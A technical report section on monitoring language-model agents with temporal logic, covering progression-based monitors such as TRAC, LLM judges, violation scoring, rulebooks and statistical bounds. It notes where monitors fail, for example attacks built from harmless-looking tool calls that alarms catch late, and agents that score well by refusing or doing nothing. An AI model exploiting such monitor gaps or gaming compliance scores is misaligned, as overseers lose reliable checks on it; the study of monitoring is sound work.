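Conversations do end, and Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use four verdicts that take this into account. They split "undecided" in two according to what the result would be if the trace ended now. A formula is "currently satisfied" if the trace so far satisfies it but some finite continuation would not, and "currently violated" in the opposite case. Here are the verdicts for the second refund agent,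 which pays before it checks identity:

| Step | Event | ¬refund U verified | G(refund → F logged) | G(refund → F[0,1] logged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Request | Currently violated | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| 1 | Refund | Permanently violated | Currently violated | Currently violated |
| 2 | Identity check | Permanently violated | Currently violated | Permanently violated |
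| 3 | Log entry | Permanently violated | Currently satisfied | Permanently violated |
| 4 | Closing message | Permanently violated | Currently satisfied | Permanently violated |

A monitor with three verdicts would report the log rule in the fourth column as undecided at every step, but one with four shows after steps 1 and 2 that a refund is waiting for its log entry. The identity rule is currently violated after step 0 only because "until" requires an identity check to happen eventually, so an alarm at that point would be premature.

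### Rewriting the formula after each step

A monitor cannot go through infinitely many continuations one by one. One way around this is progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into a formula for the rest of the trace. Alamdari and colleagues use it in TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), their method for checking language-model agents. The rules are:

- An atomic proposition becomes *true* if it holds at the current step and *false* otherwise.
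- For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor rewrites the parts and keeps the connective.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes "φ rewritten, or F φ".
- G φ becomes "φ rewritten, and G φ".
- φ U ψ becomes "ψ rewritten, or both φ rewritten and φ U ψ".

Deadlines need no extra rule because they are shorthand for combinations of "next". F[0,2] φ becomes "φ rewritten, or F[0,1] φ", and F[0,0] φ is the same as φ.

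Suppose the shop requires every refund to be logged within two steps, so the rule is R = G(refund → F[0,2] logged). An agent checks the customer's identity, issues a refund and then sends two messages without logging anything.

| Step | Event | What remains to be met | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identity check | R | Undecided |
| 1 | Refund | F[0,1] logged ∧ R | Undecided |
| 2 | First message | logged ∧ R | Undecided |
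| 3 | Second message | *false* | Violated |

At step 0 there is no refund, so the implication is true and only R remains. The refund at step 1 adds a requirement, and the deadline then counts down. After step 2 the agent must write the log entry at the next step. It sends a message instead, so *logged* becomes *false*, which makes the conjunction false. If the agent had written the entry at step 2, only R would have remained.

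The remaining formula is fairly easy to read, so a developer can see what the agent still has to do. TRAC keeps each rule as a separate formula, so it can also add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) formalises progression in the proof assistant Isabelle and proves it sound.

However, progression can reach a verdict late. The shop's fraud rule forbids any reply for four steps after a request, and its deadline rule requires one within three. After a request at step 0, the remaining formula includes F[0,2] reply ∧ G[0,3] ¬reply. No continuation can satisfy both parts, so the correct verdict is already "violated". But the rewriting rules do not turn this formula into *false* until the agent replies or the deadline runs out. F reply ∧ G ¬reply has no deadline, so the rules might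 never turn it into *false*. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an argument that such cases rarely occur in real specifications.

Winkler and colleagues close the gap by adding a satisfiability check. After each step, their program tests whether any continuation can still satisfy the remaining formula. If the trace so far satisfies the rule, the program instead tests whether any continuation can still violate it. This check takes more computing time. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that exact three-valued evaluation is PSPACE-complete. The paper's own method runs in polynomial time but does not recognise every tautology or contradiction.

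The usual alternative to progression is to convert the formula into a finite-state machine in advance and assign a verdict to each state, so that the monitor only has to follow the transitions. The machine's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on rules from recorded business processes, using 3,637 pairs of a formula and a trace, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. The machines completed 2,621 pairs and progression completed 3,535. Running both in parallel and switching to the machine once it was ready completed 3,577. When both methods succeeded, the machine was about twice as fast. The formulas that caused trouble combined many constraints, so a monitor for five short rules could use either method.

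Progression has a bigger advantage when formulas contain arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, a number x must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some point. If x goes from 0 to 3, it can never equal 2, so the violation is permanent. A state machine that treats "x rises" and "x equals 2" as unrelated propositions would not detect this. Progression inserts the current value and gets the condition that the next x must be greater than 3, which a satisfiability checker can use to detect the violation. No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind, but progression solved 32 of 36 test problems, while the machine-based method solved 19.

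### Rules that no finite trace can settle

The rule "every request is eventually answered" is written G(request → F reply). Any finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies the rule, if the agent answers all open requests and receives no more, or in a way that violates it, if the agent never answers a later request. The three-valued verdict on every finite trace is therefore "undecided".

If no finite continuation of a trace can lead to a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated", the trace is called an ugly prefix. Under the usual definition, a formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. For the request rule, every finite trace is an ugly prefix.

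An undecided trace is not necessarily ugly. After the customer's first message, ¬refund U verified is undecided, but an identity check at the next step would satisfy it and a refund would violate it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) makes the same point with an abstract "p until q".

Ferguson and colleagues point out that monitorability has several competing definitions. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, by Mascle, Neider and colleagues, uses the definition with ugly prefixes in its proofs, but its introduction gives a stricter one, under which every infinite trace must eventually lead to a verdict. A conversation that continues forever with neither a refund nor an identity check never reaches one, so the identity rule is monitorable under the first definition but not under the second.

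Formulas like the request rule are common. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart built monitors for 97 formulas based on the patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected, and 43 of the formulas (44%) were not monitorable. The monitors for these 43 had only one state, so they always reported "undecided".

Mascle and colleagues monitored the same 97 formulas with robust LTL, a version of the logic that distinguishes degrees of violation. It replaces the single question of whether *stable* always holds with four, from strict to lenient: does it hold at every step, at all but finitely many steps, at infinitely many steps, or at least once? The monitor gives each question its own three-valued answer. In the paper's example, a drone should always fly stably but takes off in strong wind:

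| Flight so far | Every step | All but finitely many | Infinitely many | At least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Unstable take-off | No | ? | ? | ? |
| Stable after that | No | ? | ? | Yes |

An ordinary monitor would report "violated" at take-off and never change its verdict. The robust monitor also shows that the drone has since flown stably for at least one step, but not whether it is stable now, because the last row stays the same if the drone becomes unstable again.

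All 97 formulas are monitorable in robust LTL. The improvement from 56% to 100% is less impressive than it looks, because a robust monitor need only be able to decide one of the four questions. For the request rule, the three stricter questions remain undecided forever. The most lenient is whether request → F reply holds at some step, and this is true at any step without a request. The monitor therefore returns "yes" as soon as the agent does anything while the customer is silent, even if the agent never replies to anyone.

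Robust monitors often give more information than ordinary ones. In 76 of the 97 cases, they could produce more distinct outputs, and where both kinds worked, the robust monitors were on average only about 1.5 times as large. However, Mascle and colleagues give an example of a formula that is monitorable in ordinary LTL but not in robust LTL.

A simpler solution for the shop is to add a deadline to the request rule. Missing the deadline would permanently violate the rule, so the monitor could raise an alarm. Another is to treat the end of a conversation as the end of the trace. Winkler and colleagues note that every formula is monitorable on finite traces, where a monitor can always report whether the formula would hold if the trace ended now. For the request rule, that verdict is "currently violated" while a customer is waiting and "currently satisfied" otherwise.

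### Counting violations by resetting

The version of TRAC that Alamdari and colleagues use in their experiments counts repeated violations. After reporting "violated" or "satisfied", it replaces the remaining formula with the original rule and continues from the next step.

The reset also deletes requirements that were still open. Suppose the rule is G(refund → F[0,1] logged), and an agent issues refunds at steps 1 and 2 and logs neither. The first refund has not been logged by step 2, so the monitor reports a violation and resets. The reset deletes the requirement to log the second refund by step 3, so the monitor counts one violation instead of two.

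Resetting after "satisfied" can be worse, because it can cause false violations. The first refund agent checks identity at step 1, which satisfies ¬refund U verified. The monitor resets, and the rule now requires another identity check before any refund. When the agent pays the refund at step 2, the monitor reports a violation, although the agent did what the shop wanted. The shop can avoid this by keeping *verified* true from the identity check onwards and using G(refund → verified), which never reaches "satisfied".

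A more accurate method for the log rule would start a separate copy of F[0,1] logged at each refund and count the copies that fail. This needs more memory, but it gives the number most people would expect from "count the unlogged refunds".

### Predicting violations

The three-valued verdict treats all continuations alike, including very unlikely and even impossible ones. Han, Li and Yin (2025), in *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic*, use the example of a car that is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. Until the car hits the obstacle, an ordinary monitor reports "undecided" because some sequence of positions avoids it, even though no braking or steering could produce that sequence. A monitor with a model of how the car moves can report the violation before the collision. Han and colleagues prove that their monitor gives no false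 alarms and misses no violations, provided that the model is exact.

Exact calculations are often too slow to do while a system is running. In *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023), Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti train a neural network to imitate a slow but exact checker. They add conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses further checked examples to limit how often the predictions are wrong. The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. An update to the system could break this assumption.

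No one has an exact model of a customer-service agent, but the agent can produce possible continuations. TRAC samples several possible next steps from the language model, runs the monitor on each, and uses the share that lead to a violation as the estimated risk. If one of five continuations contains a refund without an identity check, the estimated risk is 20%. The same method works several steps ahead.

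Small samples miss rare violations. If the true risk is 10%, there is a 59% chance that none of five continuations shows a violation. If the risk is 1%, it takes 299 continuations at every step to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. TRAC also leaves the inputs empty after the first sampled step, so in a refund agent's continuations no customer interrupts, insists or lies about having been verified. Many violations would probably happen in those situations.

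Without prediction, warnings tend to come late. Kekatos and colleagues measured how early their approval rules raised an alarm in the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o agents in AgentDojo. The alarm came before the final harmful tool call in 52% of the attacks, only at that call in 18%, and never in 30%. Early alarms had a median lead of one tool call. On the other collection, STAC, the alarm came early in only 12% of the attacks, mainly because its attacks consist of harmless-looking calls followed by a single harmful one.

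### TRAC and LLM judges

In TRAC, a language model labels single events and progression checks their order. Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with LLM judges that read the whole log and the rules in English. The logs came from language-model agents in three text-based environments. The agents had been told the rules but sometimes broke them.

| Environment | Task | Number of rules | Example of a rule |
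|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | 4 | After taking an item, examine it in the next step |
| ScienceWorld | Measure temperatures | 5 | Do not look around twice in a row |

Six models served both as judges and as labellers for TRAC: Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge had three versions. The first got only the log and the rules. The second also got one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule, and the third got those examples plus a correct list of the propositions true at each step.

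The measure was the F1 score over 40 runs per condition. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported violations that are real, and recall, the share of real violations that the auditor reports. (The calculation also counts correctly reported satisfactions.)

TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. Even with a small model as labeller, it matched or beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help them, so Alamdari and colleagues conclude that the judges' main difficulty was reasoning about the order of events rather than recognising them.

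A small labeller costs less per call than a large judge, but it has to examine every step, while a judge can read a finished log once. The saving is probably clearer during a live run, when a judge would have to reread the growing log after each step.

### A ground truth from the same monitor

The correct answers in this comparison came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels, so TRAC would score exactly 1 with those labels. When a language model supplies the labels, TRAC loses points only for labelling errors. The judges also lose points whenever they interpret a rule differently from the formula.

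The judges' reading can be better than TRAC's. For example, the rule G(look → X ¬look) forbids looking around twice in a row. If an agent looks around at steps 1, 2 and 3, steps 2 and 3 both break the rule. TRAC reports a violation at step 2 and resets, which deletes the requirement not to look around at step 3. The ground truth therefore contains only one violation, and a judge's correct report of the second counts as a false positive.

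Judges also have to assign each violation to the same step as TRAC. Under one cooking rule, the agent may take the knife only if it will cut something within four steps. The English version also requires the auditor to report a violation at the fourth step and not earlier, presumably because a judge might otherwise report it at the step where the agent took the knife, which would also be reasonable but would count as wrong.

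This design cannot detect errors in the formulas. If a formula were missing an "always", TRAC and the ground truth would contain the same error, and a judge that followed the English rule would score lower for doing so. Alamdari and colleagues translated the rules for two of the environments by hand, and even experienced researchers often make mistakes in such translations.

The comparison shows that, given the right formula, labelling and progression reproduce that formula's verdicts better than these judges did, but not that TRAC finds more of what a person would call a violation. To test that, people would have to mark violations in a sample of logs without seeing the formulas or TRAC's output. Kekatos and colleagues come closer to such a test by using AgentDojo's own record of which attacks succeeded.

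In the trucks puzzle, the language models' labels were wrong more than a fifth of the time. TRAC probably led there because the judges did badly rather than because it was reliable.

### Controlled tests of temporal reasoning

A second set of experiments by Alamdari and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They generated random traces of simple sentences, such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. The labels are obvious, models don't have to assign violations to steps, and half the traces satisfy the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

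The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B): A happens at some point and B at some later step. The complex rule had the form of a tree, with 16 possible sequences of events, any of which would satisfy it. The experiments varied three things:

| What varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between events, 1 to 1,000 steps | Small models got worse from a gap of about 10 and fell to near chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse and small ones fell to chance |
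| Number of rules, 1 to 20 | Small models got notably worse | Frontier models got worse too |
| Number of objects described per step | Small models got worse; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too |

Alamdari and colleagues tested seven rule patterns in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added. None of these formats reliably improved accuracy.

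The cause of the decline is less clear. In the first test, the traces became longer as the gap grew, so the models may have struggled with the amount of text rather than the distance between two events. The second test has a similar problem for the complex rule. The average gap was about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five, 91 with ten and 40 with twenty, so any drop between one rule and five could come from the extra rules or the longer gap.

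The models also had to answer without tools. This makes sense for a test of reasoning, but a current agent could write a short script that searches the trace for A and then for B. Such a script is a monitor, so its success would support using a program to check the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues suggest testing monitors that language models write as code.

All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and the larger ones already handled the simple rule with gaps of up to 1,000 steps. Today's models are much stronger and would probably fail only on longer traces or more complicated rules. Mohammadi's more recent step-by-step judge, for instance, missed none of the silent faults at the simulated support desk. A good judge may therefore do as well as a monitor for five short rules and a conversation of 20 steps. Progression keeps its advantage with long logs or many rules, because it makes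 no mistakes about order however long the trace is.

### Intervening before a violation

In the last experiment, Alamdari and colleagues used TRAC's predictions to change what agents did. At each step, TRAC estimated the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk exceeded a threshold, it used one of three interventions:

- Resampling: the model generates five possible outputs, and TRAC picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
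- Prompting: TRAC adds the rule at risk to the prompt, in English, and tells the model to double-check.
- Substitution: a second copy of the model, with instructions to follow the rules but not to pursue the task, chooses the next action.

The environments were the same, but two had easier tasks, with five packages instead of 20 for the truck and paint mixing in the science laboratory. Each method had 40 runs. The agents saw the rules at every step, even without an intervention.

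For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced the violation rate. The agents' progress on their tasks did not fall significantly, whereas ProbGuard's method of stopping the agent prevented most violations but also most task completions. TRAC probably did better because it replaces a risky action instead of ending the run.

"At least one of three" is a fairly weak criterion. If the interventions had no effect and the results varied only by chance, at least one would still look better than no intervention in about three out of four combinations. A shop also has to choose an intervention before it knows which one works for its agent, and the size of the improvement varied between models and environments.

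## Satisfaction vectors and scores

A monitor that checks a trace against n formulas returns n verdicts, and the satisfaction vector lists them in a fixed order. For a finished trace τ and formulas φ₁ to φₙ, the true-or-false form is

b(τ) = (b₁, …, bₙ), with bᵢ = 1 if τ satisfies φᵢ and bᵢ = 0 if it does not.

The numerical form has a margin for each formula instead, usually its robustness:

r(τ) = (ρ(φ₁, 0), …, ρ(φₙ, 0)).

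If no entry of r(τ) is zero, replacing the positive entries with 1 and the negative ones with 0 gives b(τ). The entries may have different units, so comparing the same entry across traces is safer than comparing different entries of one trace.

In this report, each entry of a satisfaction vector belongs to a different formula. Some monitoring papers use the term differently. Han and colleagues, whose monitor predicts whether a car can still avoid an obstacle, use it for a vector that contains the status of one part of a formula at successive times. If a signal must stay in some region from step 10 to step 12, their vector at step 8 is (?, ?, ?). If the signal is in the region at step 10, the vector becomes (1, ?, ?).

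### Four ways to rank three agents

A vector shows what went wrong, but a shop that has to choose one of several agents needs a ranking. There are four common ways to get one:

- All satisfied: a run passes only if every entry is 1.
- Share satisfied: the score is the fraction of entries that are 1.
- Weighted share: the same, but some formulas count for more.
- Priority order: the most important formula decides, and the next one matters only if there is a tie.

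Suppose the shop tests three refund agents in 100 conversations each. Agent A follows all four of the shop's rules in 80 conversations and breaks all four in the other 20. Agent B reveals a card number in 40 conversations and breaks no other rules. Agent C always replies late but follows the other rules. The table lists the rules from most to least important, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
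|---|---|---|---|
| Never reveals a card number | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Checks identity before any refund | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Logs every refund | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Replies within three steps | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Conversations with all rules satisfied | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Average share satisfied | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Average weighted share | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| Place by priority order | 2 | 3 | 1 |

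Agent A ranks first if only faultless conversations count, and agent B ranks first by share of satisfied rules. Agent C ranks first by weighted share and by priority order, although it had no faultless conversations.

Agent C's lead in the weighted share depends on the weights. Agent B loses 40% of the card rule's weight and agent C loses all of the reply rule's weight, so C beats B only if the card rule weighs more than 2.5 times as much as the reply rule. With weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, agent B wins by 84% to 80%. Few shop managers could say whether a leaked card number is twice or three times as bad as a late reply.

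Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, add that good weights vary between situations and that weighted sums cannot select certain compromises. Suppose three plans for a car have violation scores of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two rules, where lower is better. With weights w and 1 − w, the totals are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. Either the first or third plan always totals 5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the second.

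### Priority orders

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) compares trajectories without weights by sorting a car's rules into classes ranked by importance. Each trajectory is judged first by the most important class in which it breaks a rule, and the one whose class is less important is better. If the classes are the same, the trajectory with the smaller worst violation in that class is better, and if those are equal too, the trajectories are compared on the next class. In the paper's example, three trajectories lead past a parked car. The one that gets too close to the car ranks last. The other two break only less important rules, and the worst violation of the lane and speed rules is 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other, so the one with 0.1 ranks first.

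Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues also use the order to grade drives in situations where no trajectory could satisfy every rule. A drive passes if their optimisation method cannot find a better trajectory for the same situation. This is fairer than requiring the drive to satisfy every rule when, for instance, a pedestrian steps in front of the car and the car must either leave its lane or drop below the minimum speed.

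With numerical violation scores, a strict priority order is very sensitive to small differences. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a trajectory with scores (3.005, 100) ranks above one with (3.006, 2), because a difference of 0.001 on the more important rule outweighs a difference of 98 on the other.

No formula can convert such an order into a single score if the violations can take any real value. For every possible violation x of the more important rule, the formula would have to give the pairs (x, 0) and (x, 1) different scores, with a gap between them. The gaps for different values of x could not overlap, because the order compares x first. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that belongs to no other gap, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

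Halder and colleagues get around this by rounding violations to a few levels. In an overtaking example, the levels run from 0 to 1 for collisions, from 0 to 6 for lack of progress and from 0 to 3 for leaving the lane. In binary, these levels need one, three and two digits, so the score is

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

A trajectory with levels (0, 5, 0) scores 20 and one with (1, 4, 0) scores 48, so the collision determines the order, as it should. Rounding also makes the order less sensitive to small differences, because exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h can count as the same level. However, rounding can reverse a comparison when two trajectories fall into the same level on the more important rule, and two nearly equal violations on either side of a boundary still get different levels.

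### Rulebooks and the ScenicRules error value

Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, allow for cases where nobody can say which of two rules is more important. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes three ways two rules can relate. One can have strict priority over the other, as avoiding collisions does over using turn signals correctly. The two can have equal rank, such as staying on the drivable surface and respecting the direction of the lane. Or they can be incomparable, such as protecting property and protecting animals.

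A trace is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule with strictly higher priority. If two traces break different rules of equal rank, this definition leaves them unranked rather than tied, as it does when the rules are incomparable.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 19 rules for self-driving cars. It also uses a single score, the error value. Each broken rule adds 2^m to the error value, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In the paper's example, the top rule outranks three others, the next outranks two, and the last two outrank none. Breaking these rules adds 8, 4, 1 and 1 respectively, so a drive that breaks the top rule and one of the bottom rules has an error value of 9.

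If the rules form a strict chain, breaking a rule adds more to the error value than breaking all the rules below it. With four rules, the amounts added are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds 8 and breaking the other three adds 7 in total. In general, breaking a rule with m rules below it adds 2^m, while breaking all m of those rules adds 1 + 2 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1.

The score also works when some rules are incomparable, provided that it counts only whether a rule is broken, not how badly. Take any rule and list the m rules below it so that lower-priority rules come first. The first rule on the list has no rules below it, the second has at most one, and so on. Breaking all m of them therefore adds at most 2^m − 1 to the error value, which is less than the 2^m added by breaking the original rule. If trace x is better than trace y under the rulebook, every rule that only x breaks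 ranks below some rule that only y breaks, so y always has the higher error value.

The error value also ranks traces that the rulebook leaves unranked. Suppose the shop ranks the identity rule above the reply deadline but cannot decide how either compares with a rule against misleading promises. An agent that pays a refund without an identity check gets an error value of 2, and one that makes a misleading promise gets 1. If the shop then adds two minor rules about spelling and greetings, both ranked below the promise rule, the error value for the misleading promise rises to 4, while the value for the missing check stays at 2. The ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed its behaviour or broken the new rules.

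When violations are graded, the error value and the rulebook can rank behaviours in opposite orders. Suppose one car hits a cyclist at 5 km/h after leaving its lane, and another stays in its lane and hits the cyclist at 50 km/h. Chang and colleagues measure the severity of a collision by kinetic energy, so the rulebook ranks the slower car as better. But the slower car has the higher error value because it broke two rules instead of one.

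Averaging error values over many runs also weakens the priorities. With four rules in a chain, breaking the top rule in one run out of eight adds as much to the average error as breaking the bottom rule in every run.

Chang and colleagues tested two driving agents in simulation, one rule-based and one trained by reinforcement learning. In ordinary scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based agent broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs and the trained agent in 96.9%. Their average error values were nearly the same, at 0.127 and 0.134 on a scale where breaking every rule gives 1, so the trained agent's extra violations were probably of minor rules. In near-accident scenarios, also without pedestrians or cyclists, both agents broke at least one rule in over 96% of runs, but the rule-based agent had a much higher error value, 0.470 against 0.252.

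They also checked the rulebook against human judgement, using a dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic situations. The rulebook agreed with people's choices 80.9% of the time, and a random forest trained on such choices agreed 82.3% of the time. The median annotator agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The wording of a rule made some difference. When only the centre of the car had to be on the correct side of the road, instead of the whole car, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by 2 percentage points.

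### Outcomes that are still uncertain

A rulebook compares recorded traces, but a car must choose a plan before the people around it have acted. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a risk measure, such as the average or the worst possible violation, and a threshold for acceptable risk. A plan's score on the rule is the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if the risk is acceptable. The rulebook then compares plans by these scores. Plans with acceptable risk on an important rule all score zero on it, so less important rules can decide between them.

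In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car drives at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep its speed, slow down gently, brake hard or move one metre to the side. A pedestrian may take slowing down as an invitation to cross. The violation score for a collision is the square of the speed at impact.

| Plan | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Collision score if one does | Average collision score |
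|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Move aside | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

On average, slowing down gently is worse than keeping speed, but its worst case is better. Which plan is best depends on the risk measure and the threshold. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, keeping speed is best because it breaks no other rule. If not, the car should brake hard or move aside, depending on how much deviation from the lane is acceptable. If the limit applies to the worst case and lies between 175 and 225, slowing down gently is best. Any of the four plans can therefore be optimal under the same priorities, and someone has to choose the risk measures and thresholds, just as they would have to choose weights.

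### AgentLTL's compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez's compliance score is a weighted share. They sort their rules into six layers and give the rules within each layer equal weight. The table shows how often two of the seven models they tested passed the checks in each layer.

| Layer | Weight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the right branch | 2 | 94.6% | 86.2% |
| Uses the arguments given in the prompt | 1.5 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
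| Makes all calls in the right order | 4 | 15.3% | 68.6% |
| Makes pairs of calls in the right order | 3 | 31.2% | 80.5% |
| Makes the right number of calls | 3 | 95.0% | 88.9% |
| Gets all arguments right, including computed ones | 1 | 96.1% | 94.4% |

Computed arguments have the lowest weight because one early arithmetic mistake can make all the later arguments wrong. The layers for the order and number of calls account for about 73% of the total weight.

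Each model had 360 runs without any enforcement of the rules:

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks second for correct answers and fifth for compliance. Qwen3-Next-80B ranks second for compliance and second to last for correct answers. Across all combinations of model and task type, the correlation between the two measures is 0.60. In an extreme case, Gemma-4-26B scored 96.5% for compliance on one type of task but gave the right answer 6.7% of the time.

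DeepSeek-V4-Pro does very well on four of the six layers and badly on the two that concern order, but its overall score of 0.735 does not show this difference. Averaged over the four layers that do not concern order, it passes 96% of the checks and Qwen3-Next-80B passes 92%, so a user who does not care about order would reverse their ranking.

The two order layers also overlap. An agent that makes two calls in the wrong order can fail both the check on the whole sequence and the check on that pair. Elkoussy and Perez report that the checks on pairs account for 55% to 77% of the weight that models lose, probably because a task has one overall order but many pairs. The effective weight of a mistake depends on how many formulas cover it, as well as on their assigned weights. The shop would have the same problem if it gave points for its log rule both with and without the deadline, because a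 missing log entry breaks both.

### Vacuous satisfaction

A formula is vacuously satisfied when it holds only because the situation it covers never occurred. For example, a conversation without a refund satisfies G(refund → F logged), but it is no evidence that the agent logs refunds. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 conversations contain a refund, and the agent fails to log it in 5 of those 50. The rule holds in 99.5% of all conversations but in only 90% of those with a refund. If the agent refused every refund, the rule would hold in 100% of all conversations.

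Elkoussy and Perez's grounding test shows how much this can distort a result. An answer passes if every file and identifier it names appeared in the tool outputs, so refusals pass because they name none. Elkoussy and Perez compared their default prompt with a strict one that instructed the models to state only what they had read and otherwise say that they did not know.

| Model | Grounded, default prompt | Grounded, strict prompt | Refusals among grounded answers, strict prompt |
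|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8% | 54.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 3.7% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.6% | 13.1% | 71.4% |

The strict prompt made Gemma-4-31B eight times as likely to pass the test for grounded answers, but most of these passes were refusals. Excluding refusals, only about 4% of its answers were grounded. The refusals were not mistakes, since they followed the prompt's instructions, but they do not show that the model had learned to support its answers. Non-vacuous satisfaction can also be misleading. Qwen3.5-9B passed the test most often, but usually with a wrong answer, such as a file it had read that did not contain the function in question.

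A program can detect vacuous satisfaction by replacing the part of the formula that states the duty with *false*. G(refund → F logged) then becomes G(refund → *false*), which holds only if there was no refund. If the trace satisfies this version too, the original formula holds vacuously. The satisfaction vector can mark such entries as "not triggered" instead of 1, and a score can leave them out. The shop also needs a rule or a separate measure that rewards paying justified refunds, because otherwise the safest way for an agent to get a good score is to do nothing.

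### From many runs to a system

The results of many runs form a table with one satisfaction vector per row and one formula per column. The average of a column estimates how often the system satisfies that formula.

Such estimates need a confidence interval. If an agent breaks a rule in 8 of 200 independent runs, the estimated violation rate is 4%, and the 95% interval is about 2% to 8%. Repeated runs on the same task provide less information than runs on new tasks. Elkoussy and Perez ran each model 360 times, using 12 types of task, five levels of difficulty and two random seeds, so there were at most 120 different tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 94.4% has an interval of about 92% to 96% if all 360 runs are independent. If runs on the same task always had the same result, the interval would be about 89% to 97%.

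Column averages do not show how often violations of different rules occur in the same conversation. Agent A satisfies each of the four rules in 80% of conversations, and 80% of its conversations are faultless because its violations always occur together. If the violations were independent, only about 41% would be faultless, and if no two ever occurred in the same conversation, only 20% would be. Finding the share of faultless runs therefore requires keeping the rows of the table as well as the averages.

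Finding no violations at all does not mean that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violation in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If 300 runs produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.99%. A system with a higher violation rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 runs without a violation. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs without a violation. A single violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

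If the shop checks 20 formulas and none of the 300 runs violates any of them, it can treat "all 20 formulas hold" as one formula. The bound of 1% then applies to the chance that a run violates any formula, so it also applies to each formula separately, however the violations are correlated. If each formula was instead checked on its own set of 300 runs, with no violations, the usual correction for 20 tests raises the bound for each formula to about 2%.

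The number of relevant runs may be much smaller than 300. If only 15 of the conversations contained a refund, the bound on how often the agent fails to log one is 18%. If the 300 runs are 30 prompts repeated ten times each, and the agent always does the same thing for the same prompt, the bound is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the monitor detected every violation, and that the team did not keep changing the agent until it passed the same 300 tests.

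Even with 300 independent conversations, the bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. Suppose an agent skips the identity check half the time when customers falsely claim to have already passed it, and never otherwise. If 1% of the test conversations contain such a claim, the violation rate in the test is 0.5%, and the agent has a 22% chance of completing 300 conversations without a violation. If 10% of real customers make the claim, the violation rate in use is 5%.

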